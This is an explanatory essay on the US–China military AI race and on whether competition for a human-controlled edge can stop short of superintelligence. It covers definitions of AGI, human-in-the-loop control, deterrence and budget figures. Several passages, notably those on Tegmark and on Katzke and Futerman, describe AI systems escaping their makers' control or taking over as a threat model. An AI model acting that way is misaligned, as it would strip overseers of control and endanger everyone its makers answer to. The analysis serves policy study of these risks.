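# Military superiority through human-controlled AI, and whether the race for it can stop short of a singularity

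## What is being sought, and what would it mean to stop short of a singularity?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, look for weaknesses in enemy computer networks, steer drones and advise commanders. A state that does these things better than its rivals has a military advantage, and several states, above all the United States and China, are competing for one. As long as people command the systems, and the systems stay well short of surpassing human thinking in every field, the competition is a limited military AI race.

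A state could also aim much higher, for superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang founded a company that supplies AI developers with data. They see superintelligence more as a way to speed up all later military invention than as a new weapon, and think its sole owner might overwhelm rivals as the Spanish overwhelmed the Aztecs.

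Some strategists think the limited race is the safer of the two because its prize is limited and the loser survives. Others doubt that it can stay limited. They argue that competition for speed may remove people from decisions, and that the search for better systems may push research towards ever more general ones. Judging between these positions is hard without knowing where the limits lie, and the terms for those limits are poorly defined.

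### AGI, superintelligence and the singularity

The oldest idea here is the intelligence explosion. In 1965 the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good also called it the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much of the later debate concerns that condition.

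The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the outcome its name. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will speed up, including progress in making still greater intelligence, until people's models of the world stop working. John von Neumann had earlier spoken of a "singularity" in human history, but apparently meant ordinary technical progress that kept accelerating. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. For military competition, the relevant singularity is the point after which AI improves itself so fast that humans can no longer follow or steer events.

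Vinge argued in his essay that a race of this kind cannot stop, because the advantage from each advance in automation, including military advantage, is so compelling that outlawing it merely ensures that somebody else gets there first. He also counted teams of humans and computers among the ways to reach the singularity, and thought this would probably be much easier than building a mind from scratch. If he was right, keeping a person on the team is not enough by itself to stop short of a singularity.

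Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans. The term comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about arms races by the physicist Mark Gubrud. The paper warned that military production run entirely by advanced AI would destabilise a confrontation between roughly equal powers. Almost nobody noticed Gubrud's use of the term. According to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, a group of researchers including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again around 2002 and learned of Gubrud's use only some years later.

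Definitions of AGI have multiplied since. Hendrycks and others, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), define it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it with test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as the ability to do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as moving about, which an army would certainly need. According to Huxiu, OpenAI ties AGI to economic value and Anthropic ties it to the acceleration of research, so a model can meet one standard and fail another.

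George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. AGI means broad ability at roughly the human level, and superintelligence means broad ability far above it.

The confusion has practical effects. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, both said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither had specified a definition or a test. Astra is very capable, but Huxiu reports that the length of task it can finish alone falls from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. That drop would matter more to a commander than whether Astra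 is called AGI.

Official sources use these terms even more loosely. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article in a US Marine Corps University journal, treats superintelligence and AGI as synonyms. Since September 2026 President Trump has called AI in general "super intelligence", and China's foreign ministry said it respects that choice of words, as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?*. So an American official who promises to keep "SI" under human control probably means the AI that armed forces already have.

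An AGI could by definition do AI research, so automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work, becomes possible at AGI if not earlier. It could come earlier because a system might become skilled at AI research while remaining poor at much else. If the resulting loop keeps speeding up, it could produce superintelligence, and perhaps a singularity. None of these steps is certain. Hendrycks and colleagues make an intelligence explosion conditional on improvements that come fast and do not quickly level off. Superintelligence might also arrive over decades, slowly enough for people to keep up.

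A workable policy limit has to come before the singularity, at something others can notice while they can still act, such as automated research or a project to build superintelligence. If the limit were the singularity itself, people would by definition have lost the ability to respond by the time a breach became visible.

### What counts as human control

People control a system when they have the time, the information and the authority to approve, stop or change what it does. Military writers usually grade control by the human's position relative to "the loop", the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

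With a human in the loop, a drone that finds a vehicle cannot fire until an operator authorises the shot. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it. The Phalanx, an American shipboard gun, can work this way against incoming missiles, because a crew would be too slow to approve each burst. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. A sea mine is a crude example, and a more modern one is the loitering munition that searches for enemy radars on its own and dives on whichever it finds.

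These grades describe how a system hands decisions to people, but a person can hold the formal power to decide without being able to use it. An officer who must approve 200 targets an hour has 18 seconds for each, hardly enough to read the machine's summary, let alone check it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that the human in the loop will end up reflexively clicking "accept, accept, accept". People who trust a system too much also stop looking for its errors, which psychologists call automation bias, and a long record of correct answers encourages that trust.

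The standard example of a human doubting a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer in 1983 whose early-warning system showed American missiles on their way. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* recounts that Petrov trusted his own judgment over the system and correctly reported a malfunction. The worry is that a future officer with the same formal role would have a far more impressive machine and be less inclined to doubt it.

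More approval does not always mean more control, either. Someone who restricts a defensive gun to a small area for ten minutes and watches it closely, on the loop, may well have more control than the officer with 200 targets. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly suggest that explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks may matter more than approval of every minor engagement.

Governments have so far committed themselves to the principle of human control without defining what it requires. The firmest commitment is in the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review, which keeps a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum requiring AI for national security to be "robust, steerable, controllable" and to preserve clear lines of accountability, according to the White House's *President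 Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Accountability is weaker than control, because a court martial can hold an officer responsible for approving an action that the officer had no means of assessing.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The two governments have not yet settled which operations count as major or how much human involvement is enough (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Read literally, the agreement would allow a general to order an offensive and then leave every later choice to machines.

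### Two separate limits

"Under human control" and "short of superintelligence" sound like one condition, and people often treat them as one. They can fail separately.

| | Short of superintelligence | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans in control** | A limited military edge: drones, cyber tools and decision aids that officers can check and stop | One state commands a superintelligence, and its rivals' survival depends on that state's goodwill |
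| **Humans not in control** | Simple automated weapons trade fire faster than anyone can intervene | AI far beyond human ability acts on its own, with or without a singularity |

A superintelligence that obeys its owner breaks only the limit on capability. Its obedience would do little to reassure other states. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a rival with a very powerful AI threatens other states' survival whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. An obedient superintelligence may also be impossible. Vinge wrote that a machine of Good's kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and is now Meta's chief AI officer, has moved close to that view. In a November 2026 essay, which VOA quoted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he found it "hard to imagine" that humanity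 would keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

The opposite failure, a loss of control in war, requires neither great intelligence nor machines that improve themselves. Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed drones, each programmed to return fire at once. One drone misreads a flare as a missile launch and shoots. The other side's drones reply, nearby batteries join in, and ships are burning before either admiral has had time to intervene. This is usually called a "flash war", after the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply and most of the way back up within an hour. Some Chinese military writers speak of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds.

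Advocates of a limited race need both limits to hold, but political proposals tend to address only one. The understanding between Trump and Xi concerns who launches operations, and both governments could comply with it fully while building superintelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to ban artificial superintelligence, but a ban would not restrict the drones in the strait.

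### Dominance and monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of decisive military advantage by their effect on nuclear deterrence. Subnuclear dominance lets a state project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stays intact. A strategic monopoly also upsets the nuclear balance, leaving rivals subject to the leader's will.

Subnuclear dominance differs from a strategic monopoly in that it leaves the rival with second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate, such as a missile submarine on patrol. An attacker that destroys every airfield, silo and ministry on land can still lose its own cities if it cannot find the submarine. A state with subnuclear dominance might black out a rival's power grid, or shoot down its aircraft in a dispute over an island, but it could not safely go on to conquer the rival. A state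 with a strategic monopoly could, because it would have found the submarine or built a shield against its missiles.

Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of capabilities that would bring subnuclear dominance, such as a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices and next-generation drones. They also list capabilities that would erode deterrence itself, such as a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, the ability to locate every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops an enemy from striking back.

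This distinction is between outcomes, and it corresponds only loosely to whether an AI is superintelligent. Superintelligence looks like the most likely route to a monopoly, but some of the work of making the ocean transparent is ordinary pattern recognition. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom could warn of passing missile submarines. A narrow, obedient AI could therefore still weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which is what keeps a limited race limited. How far that could go is disputed. In a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon contends that even AGI would not make a disarming first strike reliable against a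 well-prepared nuclear power.

### Strategic stability

Both sides of the argument want to preserve what strategists call strategic stability, in which no rival gains by striking first in a crisis or by rushing to build new weapons. War is still possible under these conditions, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

Crisis stability concerns the incentive to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each knows that the other has the same fear, so each has a reason to fire even if neither wants to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

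A rough calculation shows why the fear is dangerous. Suppose a state loses $S$ if its rival strikes first, $F$ if it strikes first, and nothing if there is peace, and that it puts the chance of an imminent enemy attack at $p$. The expected loss is $pS$ from waiting and $F$ from striking, so striking looks better once $p > F/S$. If retaliation is almost certain, striking first reduces the loss very little. With $F$ at 90 and $S$ at 100, a leader would have to be more than 90% sure of an attack. If a new technology is then expected to destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, $F$ might fall to 20, and the threshold would drop to 20%. Worse, the enemy can do the same calculation and knows that its rival is more tempted to strike, which gives it more reason to strike first, so $p$ rises for both.

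All three quantities are beliefs, which is why Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses the gap between strategic reality and perception. He argues that a disarming strike using AGI might be technically impossible, but the fear that a rival was close to being able to launch one could still provoke an attack.

Second-strike capability makes a crisis more stable because it keeps $F$ close to $S$, and it may also affect how much a state hands over to machines. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the more confident nuclear powers are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A government that trusts its submarines to survive can wait out a doubtful alarm, while one that expects to lose everything in ten minutes has a motive to launch on warning or to delegate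 the decision in advance. The argument is plausible, but the paper concedes that there is still too little evidence on AI in nuclear systems to test it.

Arms-race stability concerns the incentive to build weapons, rather than the incentive to use them. Missile defence is the classic case. If one side builds interceptors, the other needs more missiles to be sure that some get through, and the first then wants more interceptors. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which removed one reason to keep adding missiles. In 1997 Gubrud worried about an extreme form of the same instability. If automated factories can multiply an arsenal quickly, rivals will feel pressure to begin the build-up first, even when nobody intends to attack.

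Fear can drive such a race even when no state intends aggression. Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer make another less safe. A navy might deploy submarine-tracking AI only to protect its own coast. Its rival sees a threat to its own nuclear deterrent and responds, and the navy takes the response as proof of hostility. Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the dilemma is sharpest when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. McIntosh (2010), in *The Transhuman Security Dilemma*, applied the idea to AI and other technologies, and wrote that rational concern about falling behind a potential adversary helps create the dilemma.

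The last concept is the escalation ladder. In *On Escalation* (1965), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn laid out 44 rungs between a minor crisis and an all-out nuclear exchange, so that leaders could see how many choices lay between them. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a shorter ladder for attacks on a rival's AI projects, as part of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, their proposal for deterrence by sabotage. It begins with spying on developers' messages, passes through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on datacentres, and ends with large-scale attacks on many datacentres and threats against assets unrelated to AI. Such a ladder is useful only if someone stops at each rung to decide whether to climb further, and the drones in the strait would climb several rungs without stopping.

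## Which race are the United States and China running?

In their published strategies, both governments call for armed forces that use AI throughout and economies that adopt it quickly. Neither has announced a programme to build superintelligence. But several companies that make the most capable AI are openly trying to build it, and armed forces buy their products. A government can therefore pursue only the limited race while its country's companies race to build superintelligence.

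### What Washington says it wants

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the closest thing to an official American call for a race to AGI. In November 2024, the first of its 32 recommendations was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. AI, cloud and datacentre companies would get multi-year government contracts, and the Pentagon would give their orders a "DX" rating, its highest priority for scarce supplies. The commission wrote that AGI would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which sounds more like superintelligence. Critics called its evidence that China was running such a race weak.

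The commission can only advise, and the Trump administration's public strategies contain no such project. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in 2025, says the country must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" but leaves private companies to build them. The government's part is to cut regulation, speed up permits for datacentres and tighten controls on chip exports.

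The plan has a short chapter on military adoption. The Pentagon is to set up a virtual proving ground for autonomous systems, list routines worth automating, and switch permanently to the automated version of each once it works. It should also secure first claim on commercial computing power in a national emergency. The officials conceded that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake, and they proposed research on the problem.

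The plan does not list AGI or superintelligence among its goals, but it also sets no limit on how capable AI may become. A company that built a superintelligence would satisfy the demand for the world's most powerful AI.

In November 2025 Trump revived the Manhattan Project comparison for a different purpose. His order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), describes an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition" to the wartime bomb programme, but it sets up an AI platform for scientists, built on the government's research data. The Department of Energy (2025), which runs the mission, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. The mission has military uses, since the department looks after the country's nuclear warheads and the Pentagon plans to draw on the platform, but it is still a long way from a state project to build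 AGI.

The limited race is clearest in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon. In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and set up seven "pace-setting projects". In one, Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, including the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours rather than years. Project Grant is meant to turn deterrence into "dynamic pressure with interpretable results", though it is unclear what that phrase means.

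The project with the widest reach, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia among the eight, and cites reports that GenAI.mil already runs more than 100,000 AI agents.

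All of this is compatible with human command, and none of it requires superintelligence. The strategy's greater risk is its haste. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the degree to which an AI does what people intend. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. New contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, a demand central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic. The public text does not mention AGI or superintelligence, but it refers to classified annexes, so outsiders cannot rule out a larger ambition.

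The administration's tone has since become somewhat more careful. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets two June 2026 directives as a turn towards a more custodial stance, though both still aim to speed up adoption.

The "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a committee, though its name suggests the project that the other documents lack. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. The order that made the term official, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives it the existing legal definition of AI and gives advisers 60 days to propose a better one. The Force will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael,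 is one of three vice chairs.

The Force's members have 120 days to report on AI's risks, standards for advanced models and the harm done by too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, citing accounts of the charter, reported that they may also consider whether laboratories should have to tell the government about security breaches. The Force could therefore slow the laboratories slightly, but Trump announced it mainly as a way to keep America ahead, and Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

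### What Beijing says it wants

China's official language is more restrained. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and called for meaningful human control. It submitted the paper to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty forum in Geneva. Global Times still cites the paper as proof that China differs from an "accelerationist" United States.

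The paper rejects only "absolute" advantage, so a government can follow it and still want better drones, better targeting and faster planning than its rival has. In Hendrycks and colleagues' terms, the paper rejects strategic monopoly but not subnuclear dominance. It is also not binding and includes no way to check what anyone builds.

China's military doctrine does allow for an advantage of that kind. Chinese strategists describe modern warfare in three stages. Engines and armour made it mechanised, networks and precision weapons made it "informatised", and AI will make it "intelligentised", with software helping to find targets, plan operations and steer weapons. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in his report to the 2022 Communist Party congress.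 One result, according to the Kroc Institute, a peace studies centre at the University of Notre Dame, is the four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, which China showed at an exercise in 2025.

Documents from the United States and China show a security dilemma, in which each country's plans give the other a reason to hurry. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University write that foreign concepts of intelligentised warfare push American forces to adopt AI faster, and that this pressure can make institutions less tolerant of careful evaluation. The Global Times article treats Hegseth's strategy as evidence of an American bid for dominance.

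China's largest public AI programme is civilian. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through industry, science, consumer goods, public services and government. It aims for smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These are targets for adoption, so a government could meet them with models well behind the best in the world, provided they were cheap and good enough.

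### Is there a Chinese state drive to superintelligence?

Some evidence suggests that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but it can equally mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. The state has backed a Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020. Chinese company leaders have been more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has described AGI as the company's goal. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. Alibaba had by then committed 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) to computing infrastructure over three years.

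The most detailed targets set by China's central government, however, are for AI adoption, and no public document shows it pooling the country's scarce chips in a single AGI project. Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their strongest models, so anyone can download and run them. A government counting on those models for a decisive lead would have good reason to stop companies from releasing them.

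The public record therefore suggests that the Chinese state's main aim is to get AI widely used. It is weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders would do with more computing power. American export controls limit China's access to the best AI chips, so its leaders may be promoting cheap models as much for lack of alternatives as by choice. If Chinese chipmakers caught up, the same leaders might pursue a quite different aim.

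### Do the budgets show an arms race?

Whether this counts as an arms race depends partly on what one measures. Scharre (2021) argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that it does not. He considered AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. He used political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more comparable rivals, caused by their rivalry. Normal growth was 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeded 10% and sometimes reached 25%.

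Military AI fell far short of this. Bloomberg Government estimated American defence spending on AI research at $5 billion in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. Scharre accepted that private companies spent far more, but said this made it even less of an *arms* race, because most of the money was not going into weapons.

For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, still only 1.3% of its total request of about $1 trillion. The amount has grown from $5 billion in 2020 by roughly 18% a year before inflation, which is above Wallace's threshold. The comparison is crude, though, because the newer category includes a lot of drone hardware and the older one counted only research.

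The 2027 budget request is harder to reconcile with Scharre's conclusion. The administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion in military spending, about 50% more than the year before, including more than $50 billion for one Pentagon group working on autonomous warfare. If Congress granted all of it, the United States would easily pass Wallace's test of growth.

However, Wallace's definition needs two racers. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, fast but below the threshold, and China publishes no figure for military AI. Many foreign analysts think the official budget leaves out a good deal of spending. The 2026 budgets therefore do not overturn Scharre's argument. The 2027 request could overturn the US half of it, but whether Chinese spending would overturn the other half is unknown. The Kroc Institute article treats the arms race as a fact and links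 it to record military spending worldwide, but it does not separate AI from everything else in those budgets.

Scharre saw no arms race, but he worried that belief in one could lead armed forces to skip tests. He gave the example of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 service members. Hegseth's readiness to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed is the kind of trade-off that worried Scharre.

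### Who sets the pace?

Scharre's measure also leaves out most of the money for advanced AI, because it tracks defence budgets and most of that money comes from private investors. This omission matters more now than in 2021. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, separates two "barely controlled" races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. The companies are openly pursuing superintelligence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that the company was turning its aim beyond AGI to superintelligence, and Meta set up its Superintelligence Labs later that year.

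Ferguson estimates that the industry could invest up to $9 trillion over five years. That would average $1.8 trillion a year, more than the entire American military budget even if Congress approved the 2027 request in full. The armed forces are a prestigious but minor customer by comparison. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

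Stated aims and spending diverge most clearly in the United States, where more of the figures are public:

| Stated aim | Money behind it |
|---|---|
| A Manhattan Project for AGI, as the congressional commission proposed | No publicly funded programme |
| A scientific effort comparable to the Manhattan Project (the Genesis Mission) | About $320 million announced in December 2025; the original cost about $2 billion in 1940s money |
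| "AI-first" armed forces | $13.4 billion requested for autonomous systems in 2026 |
| A government "at the forefront" of testing advanced models for security risks | A budget of $10 million for the federal AI standards centre, which Ferguson compares to one senior researcher's pay |
| Superintelligence, a goal of private laboratories | An unknown part of up to $9 trillion |

Most of that $9 trillion would pay for computers that also run chatbots, office software and search engines, so nobody can say how much would buy progress towards superintelligence. Even a small fraction would exceed everything in the rows above it. The most ambitious goal in the table probably has the most money behind it, although it is the one Washington has not adopted.

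The Pentagon's own rules confirm that private companies are leading AI development. Hegseth's strategy requires suppliers to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and makes this a main criterion for buying a model. The Department of War also plans to benefit from the "hundreds of billions" that private investors are putting into AI, rather than match that spending. The armed forces therefore mostly have to wait for companies to make better models, which the companies will also be designing for programmers and office workers.

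Governments still have considerable power over the laboratories. They can refuse permits, restrict chips, set the terms of contracts and demand computing power in an emergency. Beijing showed that it can go further in 2020, when it halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days before trading was due to begin. Washington has so far preferred requests. A June 2026 order asks some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release, as Ferguson recounts.

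Competition with China is one reason for this restraint. Trump had postponed an earlier version of the June order, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman, argues that rules on AI would help China gain superiority, and had raised more than $125 million in a year. Ferguson concludes that an arms-control agreement between the two countries would also calm the race between companies. That seems plausible, but the companies would still compete with each other, as they did for customers and researchers long before they could appeal to national security.

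Rivals have to judge all this from outside. A Chinese planner sees an American government that demands the world's most powerful AI, gives its military each new model within a month, and lets companies pursue superintelligence. The planner would take little comfort from the companies being private, because Washington could take control of a successful system by contract or by law. An American planner has the same difficulty with Alibaba. Its chief executive has named superintelligence as the goal, and the Chinese government could simply take the result.

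## Why might a race for a limited military edge be more stable than a race to superintelligence?

Neither government can be sure which race the other is running, so it matters a good deal whether one is really safer than the other. The case for the limited race rests on four premises:

- The prize is limited. At most the leader gains subnuclear dominance, which would not let it rule its rival.
- The loser survives. It keeps its government, its laboratories and its nuclear deterrent, and can try to catch up.
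- Commanders want to keep control of their weapons, because a weapon that ignores orders is useless to them and may be dangerous.
- Rivals can see and counter each advance, so no single step changes the balance very much.

If all four premises hold, a state that falls behind has little reason to risk a nuclear war over it, and the leader has little reason to build machines that nobody can stop. A race to superintelligence could make all four false. Evidence from nuclear strategy, war games, the battlefield and AI research bears on whether they are true of the limited race.

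*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that a race needs a finish line, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. AI provides one, the paper argues, only if it brings a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world. Without that prize, losing is much less frightening, because the leader cannot dominate everyone else and the others may catch up. By this definition, competition for a limited military edge is not strictly a race, since nobody ever wins it. The lack of a finish line might make the competition calmer or only prolong it.

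### An arms race or a suicide race

The physicist Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, distinguished an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He argued that the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would build powerful AI first and use it for military superiority, would start a suicide race with China.

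The argument depends on which comes first, AGI or a way to control it. Tegmark thinks companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first will probably lose control of it. As evidence, he pointed to shrinking forecasts of the time until AGI, and to safety work that mostly trained models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals. He also challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling an AGI. If someone solved the control problem before anyone built AGI, the contest would become an arms race again, and the winner might gain a monopoly.

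Tegmark's alternative is tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Governments would go "full steam ahead" with any tool that met national safety standards, as they do with medicines and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its makers could show quantitatively that it was safe enough. Regulators already require such evidence for jet engines, whose failure rate Tegmark puts below 0.0001% per hour. He expects each country to adopt these standards out of self-interest, so the plan would not need a treaty to get started.

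The essay would permit military AI. Tegmark wrote that existing military AI was tool AI because military leaders do not want to lose control of their technology. This third premise is rather weakly argued, since it infers what the technology is like from what commanders want, even though commanders also want to win. In 2024 the claim fitted most drones and targeting software well enough. It fits the commercial models on GenAI.mil less well, because even their developers often cannot explain them. Since tool AI is controllable by definition, someone has to check whether each new system still qualifies.

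Readers of *The Hopium Wars* raised other objections. One thought the main question was whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who fears a Chinese victory more than a runaway machine might race anyway. Another reader quoted a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, in which a character predicts that the missile race will be followed by a race to build strategic computers. A machine that calculates ten moves ahead always beats one that calculates eight or nine, so each side has to keep enlarging its own. Lem's two powers want only a better tool for their generals, but they end up as pawns in a game between the machines.

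### The Manhattan Trap

Tegmark's argument will not persuade anyone who expects engineers to solve the control problem. Katzke and Futerman (2024) do not rely on it in *The Manhattan Trap*. They grant the two assumptions behind the race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

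A decisive military advantage has to come suddenly, because rivals could match gradual gains with their own projects, and it has to defeat nuclear retaliation. A nuclear-armed rival that understands this will see the project as a threat to its existence, and may attack datacentres or chip factories before the project is finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited strike, hoping to keep the war small.

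Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the leader could escape this danger and find a flaw in each. First, its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing. Second, the leader might keep its project secret, but the computing power needed would be hard to hide. A shorter version of the argument, AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), adds that rivals would watch energy use and the movements of well-known researchers. Third, rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but that implies a race too close for anyone to spend time on safety. The leader would also lose its advantage if rivals could steal its work, yet preventing theft would give them more reason to attack.

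The next threat is loss of control. A system that could overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would endanger its own makers if it escaped their control. A leap large enough to produce a monopoly probably requires automated AI research, which would also leave engineers the least time to adapt their methods of control, making an accident more likely.

The last threat is to the winner's own political system. The few people in charge of an obedient superintelligence would have the same advantage over their country's courts, legislature and army as over foreign states. If the United States won the race, it might therefore lose its own democracy, even though it had raced in the name of democracy.

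Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If $r$ is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected value of holding back is $10r$ and that of racing is $2r + (1 - r)$, so holding back is better whenever $r$ exceeds 1/9. A government that was 89% sure its rival would race should race too, but one that was only 85% sure should hold back.

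The threshold is very low because winning alone is assigned a value of only 2. At a value of 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident that its rival won't race. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The case for such a low value depends on the three threats. A leader who thinks that engineers can control a superintelligence and that the other side is bluffing will value winning alone more highly.

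Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because haste increases several dangers, including AI takeover, catastrophic misuse and preventive war. Technical safety research addresses only some of these. Racing also leaves less time to negotiate agreements and pass laws.

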